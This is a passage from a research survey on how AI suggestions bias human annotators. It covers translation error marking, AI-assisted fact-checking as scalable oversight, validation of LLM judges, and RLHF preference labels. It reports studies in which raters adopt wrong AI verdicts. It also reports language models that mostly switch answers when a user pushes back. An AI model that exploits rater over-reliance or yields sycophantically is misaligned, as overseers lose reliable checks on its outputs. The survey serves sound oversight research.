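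The rank correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.38 without suggestions to 0.53 with them. For scores calculated from the marks alone, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan attribute the second increase to the marks the program had supplied, and the first to "unified priming", meaning that everyone started from the same highlighted errors. Unified priming is very close to shared anchoring. They claim automation bias was low only in the sense that annotators did not blindly accept what the program marked.

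The researchers support this claim with three tests. In the first, annotators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, which rules out growing complacency. In the second, they garbled part of some translations and left the damage unmarked, so that annotators who looked only at highlighted words would miss it. An example is "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Annotators saw both the garbled and the original version.

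| Annotators who | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the garbled words | 56% | 71% |
| Marked more errors in the garbled version | 54% | 61% |
| Gave the garbled version a lower score | 86% | 76% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that marks did not stop people from reading the rest of the text. The third row suggests the opposite, since assisted annotators were less likely to lower their score. The test also covers only blatant errors that the program missed, so it does not show whether annotators accept marks on correct words.

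The third test measured how often annotators accepted the program's marks before and after they met one of these unmarked errors. They accepted 84% of the marks in the document just before the error and 73% in the document just after. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan take the drop as a sign that annotators noticed the program's mistakes. The drop also suggests that annotators had accepted some earlier marks because they trusted the program, since its other marks presumably did not get worse from one document to the next.

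When the program marked no errors, annotators added none in 88% of cases. The researchers infer that the program misses few errors, but annotators who relied on it too much would produce the same figure.

The best evidence that the suggestions improved the scores comes from detailed expert ratings of the same translations, which WMT had already collected for a separate evaluation without these suggestions. The assisted scores correlated with the expert ratings at 0.29, and the unassisted scores at 0.24. As in Schulz and colleagues' mixed pairs, only one side had seen the suggestions, so a shared suggestion can't have produced this agreement. The improvement is small, however, and much smaller than the rise in agreement among the assisted annotators.

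The suggestions may also have favoured GPT-4's translations. They came from a program that runs on GPT-4, and both the program and the annotators who saw its marks ranked GPT-4's translations first. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan treat this as a weakness and advise against using such data to judge automatic metrics. The possible bias resembles the advantage that parsers gained when scored against gold standards made from their own output.

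### False marks planted among real ones

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, ran the test that the earlier study lacked. Their annotators were professional translators who regularly mark translation errors under a more detailed scheme that also records each error's type. In one document per language pair, the researchers planted false marks on words that none of three earlier annotators had flagged. They graded all the false marks as major and mixed them with real marks made by a person. The annotators did not know where any of the marks came from.

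| | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| False marks deleted | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| False marks changed | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| False marks kept as they were | 12.8% | 24.8% |
| Median annotator kept | 8.8% | 13.5% |

Riley and colleagues had expected annotators to keep almost none of the false marks. The averages are higher than the medians because a few people kept far more than the rest, including one English–German annotator who kept 78.8%. Over-reliance was therefore concentrated in a minority of the professionals, which limits its effect on agreement because two people must keep the same false mark for it to count as a match. If annotators decide independently, two of them would both keep a false mark at most about 6% of the time in English–German and 2% in Chinese–English.

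Riley and colleagues' study also supports the view that real suggestions can help. Annotators who started from a program's marks usually agreed better with a reference set than those who started from scratch. The reference set came from people who had revised human marks, so the program had not influenced it. The researchers caution that both of their programs were reasonably good and that weaker ones might not help.

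### Use in later evaluation campaigns

The assisted protocol has become easier to use, but it does not appear to have become WMT's standard method. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) made it a ready-made option in *Pearmut*, a platform for human evaluation of translation, and they list WMT's 2026 general translation task among the platform's users. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators used error span annotation for all but two language pairs, and its abstract does not mention marks made in advance. For 2026, WMT planned a "contrastive" version, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side (WMT, 2026).

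Showing annotators three translations at once instead of one offers similar benefits without a machine's suggestions. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrastive ESA* that it cut the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54, and the average difference between two annotators' scores from 20 points to 17 on the 100-point scale.

Interest in suggestions will probably continue because annotators agree so little on this task without them. Almaghout and colleagues analysed data in which expert annotators' error spans matched with an F1 of only 0.51, even when a single shared character counted as a match. They propose that people and models work together to make evaluation more reliable.

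### Which explanations fit

Expertise probably helps, but none of the four studies compared experts with novices on the same task. Consistent with this, the professionals in Riley and colleagues' experiment deleted most false marks, but they differed greatly from one another, so professional experience does not protect everyone. The untrained students in the Covid-19 study also made many corrections, so raters do not need expertise to resist a bad suggestion when the error is obvious.

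Clear rules are a poor explanation for the small changes, because raters did not agree well without suggestions. Alpha was about 0.65 for diagnostic reasoning, kappa was 0.48 for the tweets and 0.57 for the hateful posts, and translation scores correlated at 0.38. Categories clear enough to leave little room for influence should have produced higher agreement.

The quality and completeness of the suggestions fit the results better. Agreement changed least where the suggestions were mediocre, as in diagnostic reasoning, or did not include the final label, as with the hateful posts. It rose most on the students' check tweets with the fixed model, which was almost always right, and somewhat less with the updated model, which was right slightly less often. Translators accepted suggestions less often after they met an unmarked error, which also suggests that visible mistakes make people more careful.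 But neither Eckman's listers nor the participants in the emissions experiment reacted this way.

Small samples make these findings of little change less certain. Schulz and colleagues' medical task had only two unassisted experts as a control group, and in one round alpha between them fell to −0.47 because one of them used a single label very differently. For the 500 hateful posts, chance variation in which posts were chosen makes the kappa of 0.57 uncertain by roughly 0.05 in either direction, so the reported difference of 0.02 is compatible with a true effect of 0.07.

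Several of the tests could not have detected even strong anchoring. Students could do well on the check tweets by blindly accepting suggestions, and the filter for hateful posts guaranteed high agreement with or without hints. The Covid-19 and translation researchers both reported stable rates of acceptance or editing, but these show only that behaviour did not change during the task. An annotator who kept four out of five false marks throughout would also have a stable rate.

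## Fact-checking AI answers with an AI assistant: validating scalable oversight

Translators can find errors without a program's marks, even if the marks save time. People who check an advanced AI system's work may need help, because they can't always tell on their own whether a long technical answer is right. Scalable oversight covers methods that use AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well alone. For example, one model might criticise another's answer, or two models might argue opposite sides of a question while a person decides. Developers train models partly on human judgements, so poor judgements can lead training to reward answers that merely look good.

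Such a method is hard to validate because nobody has a reliable answer to compare with the raters' verdicts on the questions it is meant for. Agreement between the raters can't replace that answer, since a persuasive mistake in an AI's critique could convince all of them. Researchers therefore test these methods on questions that are hard for the raters but that better-prepared people have already answered.

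### A test with 1,918 sentences

Google DeepMind ran such a test on fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold standard.

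The researchers also trained a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to check facts in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material on each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotations as evidence.
4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

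The model ran these steps 50 times for each sentence, and an average of about 33 runs were usable. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of usable runs that reached it became the AI's confidence. Confidence therefore measured how consistent the model's verdicts were, and it was a fairly good guide to accuracy.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Prolific participants, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually. A majority vote of about five of them was right on 80.6% according to the main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix, both lower than the AI's accuracy.

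### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of them, while people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdict for the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, more than either the AI or people alone.

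People beat the AI by 10.8 points on the 280 sentences, which make up 14.6% of the set, so the total rises by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points. The researchers acknowledge that the method might do slightly less well on new material, because they chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

Routing by confidence works because people and the AI find different sentences hard. If people had done as badly as the AI on the same 280 sentences, handing those sentences to them would not have improved accuracy. If people could see the AI's verdict and adopted it at rate u, whether it was right or wrong, the gain would shrink to (1−u) × 1.6 points. At u = 1, the raters would agree on every sentence, but the combination would be only as accurate as the AI alone.

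### Ten versions of the assistant

In the next experiment, Jain and colleagues divided participants into ten groups of about 72 people and varied what each group saw. One group worked unassisted. Eight groups saw different selections from the AI's output, such as its search results, chosen quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which paired one AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was inaccurate.

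The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for some of the groups. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and is not itself a published figure.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

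Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdict did best where the AI was right and worst where it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of unassisted raters. Adding the AI's confidence gave a similar pattern. The experiment had an unassisted group, so the drop from 61.5% to about 45% measures over-reliance directly, which the emissions experiment could not do.

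The raters did use some judgement. If every wrong rating on these sentences repeated the AI's wrong verdict, the uptake rate for the full output was about 0.5 where the AI was right and 0.27 where it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the AI despite having read several warnings that it could be mistaken, and a bonus for accuracy equal to an hour's pay did not reduce this over-reliance.

Showing raters the AI's verdict and a confidence score, without the reasoning, also made them significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant harm, but this is weak evidence that doing so is safe. Accuracy was still lower than without the verdict, and the largest estimated harm among the non-significant conditions was almost as big as the harm from showing a verdict with confidence.

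Only search results combined with selected quotations raised overall accuracy significantly. They helped where the AI was right and caused no measurable harm where it was wrong, perhaps because the quotations can be useful even when the verdict is wrong. The evidence for the overall improvement is modest, however, since the p-value was 0.023 and this was one of nine comparisons. Search results without the quotations made little difference (68.7%), and the debate group scored 64.9%, not significantly different from the unassisted group. The debate also had twice as much text as any other version, so some people may have ignored it.

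### What practice changed

The groups were too small for a good majority vote, so Jain and colleagues ran another round with search results and evidence. A majority vote was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining those votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set.

The evidence may explain little of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round, whereas anyone from the earlier experiments could join this one. Jain and colleagues mention practice as a possible reason for the high score, and their final round suggests that it mattered. In that round, practised raters combined with the AI reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence.

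On the 280 doubtful sentences, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time unassisted, up from 67.3%, and evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Those who saw the full output with verdicts and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, a statistically significant drop. The verdict, which had roughly no net effect on novices' accuracy, lowered the accuracy of these better raters. The uptake model gives the same result, because adopting an answer that is right 60.5% of the time lowers accuracy more when the rater's own answers are better.

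Current models would probably check these sentences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, leaving fewer sentences where people could improve on the AI. The method would still need some group of sentences that people check better than the AI does, and showing people the AI's verdict would still tend to shrink that advantage.

### What the raters' agreement would have shown

Jain and colleagues report accuracy but no statistic for agreement between raters, so agreement has to be estimated from accuracy. The estimate for the 280 sentences assumes that all raters in a group are equally accurate on sentences the AI got right, equally accurate on those it got wrong, and otherwise independent. Two unassisted raters would then agree on 0.713² + 0.287², or 59%, of the sentences the AI got right and on 0.615² + 0.385², or 53%, of those it got wrong. Weighting these by the AI's 60.5% accuracy gives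 57% overall.

| What raters saw | One rater right | Two raters agree | Agreed answer right | Agreed answer wrong, where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67% | 57% | 81% | 28% |
| Search results and evidence | 73% | 62% | 88% | 24% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 66% | 80% | 60% |

Raters label more accurately when they see only the evidence, but a researcher who had only the agreement figures would choose to show them the AI's verdict. Raters who see the verdict agree nine points more often than unassisted raters, though the answers they agree on are no more likely to be right. When they agree on a sentence the AI got wrong, they usually repeat its mistake.

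Since some sentences are harder than others for everyone, actual agreement would be higher than in the table, and agreed answers would be less reliable. Seeing the same quotations also influences raters in common, even without a verdict. If the AI picked quotations from one side of a disputed question, several people could draw the same wrong conclusion. The study can't show how often this happened because it classifies sentences by whether the AI's verdict was wrong, not by whether its evidence was misleading.

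### When people validate a judge whose verdict they have seen

Many researchers now score AI outputs with an AI judge, a language model that grades answers against instructions or a reference answer. To justify this, they have people grade a sample and report how often the judge agrees with them. A judge that always gives the same grade to the same answer may still disagree with the human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

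The test becomes circular if people see the judge's verdict first. Their labels are meant to be an independent check, but whenever a person adopts the verdict, the judge is compared with itself. This raised GPT-4's score in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

*RobustMAD* (2026) tests how well small models can inspect photographs of industrial products for defects. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers for the open-ended questions and also graded the models' replies. The researchers recognise that GPT-5 might favour answers resembling its own and cite human validation as a safeguard. Five experts saw GPT-5's score and explanation and marked whether they agreed, which they did in 93.8% of cases.

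The 93.8% figure can't establish how good the judge is, because judges of very different quality could produce it. If the experts adopted the judge's score 60% of the time, they would have matched it about 85% of the time working alone. If they adopted it 80% of the time, they would have matched it only 69% of the time working alone. The researchers acknowledge that blind scoring would minimise anchoring. The judge may still be good, and it did not obviously favour its own family, since it gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash an average of 3.71 out of 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 2.73.

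*AuthTrace* (2026), which tests how systems gather evidence from one author's writings, used both kinds of check. For each of two evidence measures, one annotator marked 1,000 of the judge's decisions "agree" or "disagree", agreeing with 91.2% and 88.4% of them. For a third measure, the annotator independently scored 200 answers from 0 to 3. These scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the judge's, and the annotator and judge agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was correct. The independent check gave the lowest agreement, as anchoring would predict, but judging a whole answer may also be harder than judging one piece of evidence.

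An annotator who marks "agree" under a judge's explanation mostly reports whether the explanation seems reasonable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that this is a poor test of language models, because their output often sounds coherent and plausible even when it is wrong.

### What blind checks reveal

Blind checks take little more work, and several recent studies used them. In *The Culture Within* (2026), three annotators each labelled 35 model responses as consistent or inconsistent with a documented cultural norm, without seeing the labels from two AI judges. They agreed with one judge on 85.7% of labels (kappa 0.72) and with the other on 86.7% (kappa 0.73). These rates are lower than the 93.8% in *RobustMAD* but easier to interpret.

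The disagreements also showed that the first judge was too strict by human standards. People agreed with 96% of its verdicts that a response was consistent with the norm, but the published figures imply that they agreed with only 76% of its verdicts that a response was inconsistent. If the annotators had seen the verdicts, they might have accepted many of the overly strict ones, which would have hidden the pattern.

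A blind check can also test for favouritism. The three raters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) knew neither the judge's scores nor which model had helped produce each text. The judge scored texts written with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and those written with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference was not statistically significant, but if the raters had seen the judge's scores, they might have moved towards them for both families, making such a gap harder to find.

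A judge can agree with a human panel more than the panel's members agree with each other, even if it is no better at rating than they are. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) points out that researchers often compare the judge with the average of several people's scores, which partly cancels individual noise, but compare people with each other one at a time.

But hiding the judge's verdict leaves people with a difficult task. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, notes that even trained experts tire, miss details and grade long answers inconsistently. Dietz instead proposes that experts decide what a good answer should contain and the AI look for it. For a question about avocado farming in Mexico, an expert might highlight a passage about criminal groups and note that rising demand has led to more crime. The AI then turns the note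 into a standard question and searches all the answers for material that addresses it.

The design resembles the evidence condition in Jain and colleagues' study, in that the AI searches and people judge. Dietz describes a prototype and does not measure whether it makes evaluations more accurate. The AI can still make matching mistakes, and experts see its matches while checking them.

### AltRA-Test

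A percentage of matching labels doesn't show whether a model judge is good enough to replace a person, since people also disagree with each other. The earlier Alternative Annotator Test compares the model with each human annotator in turn. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to a judge, using three graduate students who saw the same material as the judge but not its verdict. But the test requires the same people to label all the items.

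Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November 2026 that works when different people label different items. It needs at least three human labels per item:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Calculate alpha for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on every item with the model's and calculate alpha again.
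4. Repeat the procedure several hundred times to see how much the difference varies by chance.

The model passes if alpha with its labels is reliably no lower than human alpha minus a margin. The default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so alpha with the model's labels must reliably be at least 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With each model's best prompting method, 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. One set of photographs had known labels, which allowed a check of the test itself. On that set, the test passed eight of the nine model and prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

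### When people and the model share a bias

A model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will agree with them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gives the example of editing "results suggest M may reduce noise" to "M reduces noise", which only removes words but makes the claim stronger. An annotator who looks only for added content will see no difference between the two claims, and a model judge with the same habit will agree.

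Omar and colleagues simulated a shared bias. For each item, they chose one wrong label in advance and gave every error by a simulated person or model a 50% chance of being that label. AltRA-Test still worked well, passing 100% of the models that were more accurate than the people and 2% of those that were less accurate. When only the people had the bias, it passed 91% of the better models and still only 2% of the worse ones.

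These results are less reassuring than they appear, because the simulations don't include people who have seen the model's labels. The simulated bias affects which wrong label someone chooses, but each person still makes errors independently. A wrong verdict on the screen is worse because it makes everyone more likely to err on the same item. Omar and colleagues also state that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

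The uptake model can show what would happen if they had. In the earlier example, raters working alone are right 80% of the time, the two categories are equally common, and u is 0.6 when raters see a suggestion. The table applies the test's rule to three judges, assuming enough items to ignore chance variation. Each arrow runs from alpha among three people to alpha after the judge's label replaces one person's label.

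| Judge | People worked alone | People saw the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.36 → 0.44, passes | 0.65 → 0.74, passes |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.36 → 0.28, fails | 0.53 → 0.64, passes |
| Coin flip | 0.36 → 0.12, fails | 0.42 → 0.54, passes |

With unassisted raters, the test accepts the judge that is better than they are and rejects the other two. Once the raters have seen a judge's labels, even a judge that labels by coin flip passes. Its labels raise alpha because every rater has copied some of them, so they match each rater more often than the raters match each other. For the judge that is right 70% of the time, replacing a person's label with the judge's raises agreement when u exceeds about 0.14. Better statistics can't correct this, because the problem is how people produced the labels.

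### Agreement where nobody knows the answer

Oversight of advanced AI will often involve questions with no answer key. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and they suggest that good labels may already not exist for moral questions. Their own gold standard was a majority vote of three people, which they partly reviewed and found very accurate. It was useful because those people had special training and the study doesn't mention showing them AI verdicts.

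If people work independently and their agreement is clearly above chance, it can still show that a question has a stable answer for people like them. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only where alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that assigned random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but it passed most of the time when alpha was below 0.05, because the human labels were then nearly random too.

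A model that passes with such labels can stand in for a typical member of the group but may still be a poor substitute for some members. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all annotators, but only one also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three narrowly failed among Latinx annotators.

None of this shows that the shared answer is true, or even that people held it before someone asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes give answers that don't express a real attitude, and that a judge's agreement with such answers is meaningless. It proposes checking whether the labels change when the question is worded or framed differently. Researchers can do this without an answer key, as long as raters don't see a verdict first.

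## Preference data and the reward models trained on it

Human judgement enters chatbot training mainly through comparisons. A rater reads a request and two possible answers and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the choices. Either way, anything that influences the raters' choices also influences the chatbot.

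### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability P of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on d, the score of A minus the score of B:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Solving for d gives:

d = ln(P / (1 − P))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of preferring A. Raters split evenly when the scores are equal, and 73% of them prefer A when A scores 1 higher.

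During training, each recorded choice adds a loss of −ln(P) if the rater chose A and −ln(1 − P) if the rater chose B. If a share p of the raters chose A, the average loss for that pair is:

−p ln(P) − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The slope of this loss with respect to d is P − p, so the loss is lowest where P equals p. A reward model that fits the pair well therefore sets the score gap d to the log-odds of the recorded share p, regardless of why the raters chose as they did.

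Developers usually want the share of raters who prefer one response over another to describe people in general. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the common assumption that each label is a random draw from the whole population's preference. The same assumption makes inter-rater agreement informative, but it fails when raters see the same suggested label first.

### What a suggestion does to the scores

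Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A when they work unaided, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. All of them then see a suggestion, and half adopt it (u = 0.5). If the suggestion favours A, the recorded share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80%, and the gap grows to 1.39. If it favours B, the share is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, and the gap becomes −0.85. The same raters reading the same answers can therefore appear to prefer either one, depending on the suggestion.

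| Raters who prefer A unaided | Score gap, no suggestion | Gap when A is suggested | Gap when B is suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.20 | −0.41 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.66 | −0.10 |

At this uptake rate, suggesting B puts B ahead even when 95% of people prefer A. A much lower rate is enough when preferences are closer. If 60% prefer A, suggesting B puts B ahead once the uptake rate u exceeds one sixth.

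As in the earlier example of a quote that readers interpret differently, agreement would not reveal the problem. On the 60% pair, agreement rises from 52% to 58% even when the suggestion has reversed the majority.

Hiring more raters doesn't help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can make raters' choices correlate, which reduces the effective sample size. In this example, if the suggestion is equally likely to favour either answer, the recorded share will be near 80% or near 30% even with thousands of raters. An estimate from about four unaided raters would vary just as much.

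A real reward model learns patterns across many pairs rather than fitting each pair separately, so the damage depends on whether the suggestions lean the same way on similar answers. If they favour either answer at random, the 60% share becomes 55% on average and the gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.20. If they lean consistently, the model can learn a preference that the raters don't have. For example, if raters don't care about length but the suggestion favours the longer answer 80% of the time, then at u = 0.5 they choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.62 in favour of length.

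### When the reward model makes the suggestions

The reward model itself can be the source of the suggestions:

1. The reward model scores both answers, and the rater sees which one scored higher.
2. The rater chooses, adopting the suggestion half of the time.
3. Developers retrain the reward model on the choices.

If the reward model starts out wrongly favouring B on the 60% pair, it suggests B, and only 30% of the recorded choices go to A. Retraining sets the gap to −0.85, so the next version suggests B again. If the model starts out favouring A, the gap settles at 1.39. In both cases the new data support the model's initial preference, whether or not it was right, and further rounds of retraining leave the gap unchanged.

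Test labels collected with the same suggestions would not expose the error. The next table shows how often the option the reward model scores higher matches a rater's choice, assuming that people split 60–40 on every pair.

| Pairs on which the model favours the majority's answer | Match with choices made after its suggestion | Match with unaided choices |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 77% | 54% |
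| Half (no better than a coin flip) | 75% | 50% |

On assisted labels, a reward model that captures nothing about people's preferences scores 75%, only five points below one that captures them perfectly. Developers whose model scored 77% would probably be satisfied, but the same model scores 54% on unaided choices, where the highest possible score here is 60%.

The error persists because every rater sees the higher-scoring answer as the suggestion. If answers were instead suggested in proportion to the model's estimated probabilities, a model that wrongly put the share for A at 30% would suggest A to 30% of raters. The recorded share would be 45% after the first round and 52.5% after the second, and would keep approaching the true 60%.

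Some developers already let a reward model shape its own training data, though without showing its choice to raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the curation of 26 million preference pairs. In the first stage, the researchers repeatedly searched for new pairs similar to those their current reward model got wrong, judged against human labels. This makes the model less likely to reinforce its own errors, as long as the human labels do not depend on it. In the second stage, they kept an existing label without rechecking it if the reward model put the probability that it was correct above 50%. A wrong label could therefore survive if the reward model made the same mistake. They also filtered the data with another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs.

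Students who rated answers for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, first read a shared list of model-written features that a good answer should have, including five written by Claude 3 Opus. They picked the five features on the whole list that they considered most important, then chose between the answers. They agreed on 70% of choices about helpfulness and 86% of choices about harmlessness. A list of features leaves raters much more room for judgement than a verdict does, but it could still steer them all towards the same criteria.

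### How firmly people hold their preferences

A suggested label can influence raters more when they have no firm preference of their own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of answers, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then used only the "much better" pairs to test models.

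In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from research on choice blindness to test whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. In the original choice blindness experiment, participants chose between two photographs of faces, and experimenters secretly switched the chosen photograph for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page displayed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Four of these pages per person displayed the answer the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other answer or say whether the displayed one had been A or B.

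Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants noticed none of their four swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That participant's reaction was not typical. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 matched the answer the participant had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it". Many people may have remembered their own reasons without reading the page closely. Nine participants flagged none of their swaps during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people also knew more than they first reported.

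Wu used language models to sort the justifications and then checked the results manually, changing 3 labels. In a second round, three more language models audited only the justifications that seemed to draw on the swapped answer, and 13 labels changed. The difference is consistent with the old finding that checkers who see a label tend to keep it, although the second round may simply have applied a stricter standard.

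Participants in Wu's experiment first chose without help, and the page then misled them about their own choice. The result shows that people often don't object when a system attributes the wrong preference to them. This matters for suggested labels mainly because it makes raters' silence poor evidence that they agree. The experiment doesn't measure anchoring on a model's suggestion, because participants had already chosen. They also didn't choose again, so the result doesn't show how many would have changed their recorded preference.

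Using language models as raters does not avoid the problem. Wu had 15 models compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly and falsely told them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When a user instead said that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time, among the 13 models with valid results.

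### Whether there was a preference to record

In *Position*, which warns that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, or answers from people with no real opinion. One annotator scored the same routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

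In another 32% of the cases, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it looked balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues selected all of these cases for inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among preference labels in general.

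The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot are. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Annotators with more consistent ratings rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

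Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased in one direction and will not average out. Part of the pattern could arise because annotators who rate nearly every request close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. The researchers argue against inattention as an explanation because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They acknowledge that it remains an open question whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

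Suggestions would make unstable judgements harder to find. A rater who chooses at random between two responses repeats a choice half of the time. If the same suggestion appears both times, and the rater adopts it with probability u = 0.5 and otherwise chooses at random, the rater repeats the choice 62.5% of the time. The answers would then look more like genuine preferences, although the added consistency comes from the suggestion.

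### What raters choose after seeing an endorsement

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the nearest test of a suggested preference in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They gave 75 crowdworkers pairs of answers to questions, with an invented note such as "85% of people believe that System A is better." Each pair appeared twice, with the note favouring a different answer each time. Workers chose the endorsed answer both times for 47% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices.

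That result would mean a u of 0.47 if each worker had a fixed preference on every pair, or 0.37 if workers otherwise chose at random. Some of this apparent uptake is probably unrelated to the endorsement. In another part of the study, the note said only that one system liked apples and oranges, and workers chose the system it mentioned both times for 35% of pairs. The note about popularity also claimed the support of a large majority, which may influence workers more or less than a model's opinion would.

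Language models can also influence ratings by criticising answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), some labellers saw a model's critiques while they evaluated another model's answers. They found flaws in answers to 78% of inputs, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The lower ratings may well have been more accurate, but they show that a model's criticism can change the judgements that developers use for training.

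Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, followed such an influence all the way to what an algorithm learned. Their participants compared routes in a simple computer game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. There are at least two reasonable ways to judge a route:

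- Partial return is the total number of points collected along the route.
- Regret is how many points the vehicle's decisions cost compared with the best possible ones.

A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination may look better by partial return but worse by regret. Researchers randomly assigned participants to see each route's partial return, its regret or neither, with about 40 people in each group. Although nobody told participants to use the numbers, seeing either one shifted their choices significantly towards judging routes by that measure.

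The researchers then used the choices to train reward functions, which play the same role as reward models. When the training method matched the displayed number, the reward functions led to near-optimal play more often than those trained on the control group's choices, at nearly every dataset size. The influence helped here because the displayed numbers came from the game's true scoring rules, for which chatbot developers have no equivalent.

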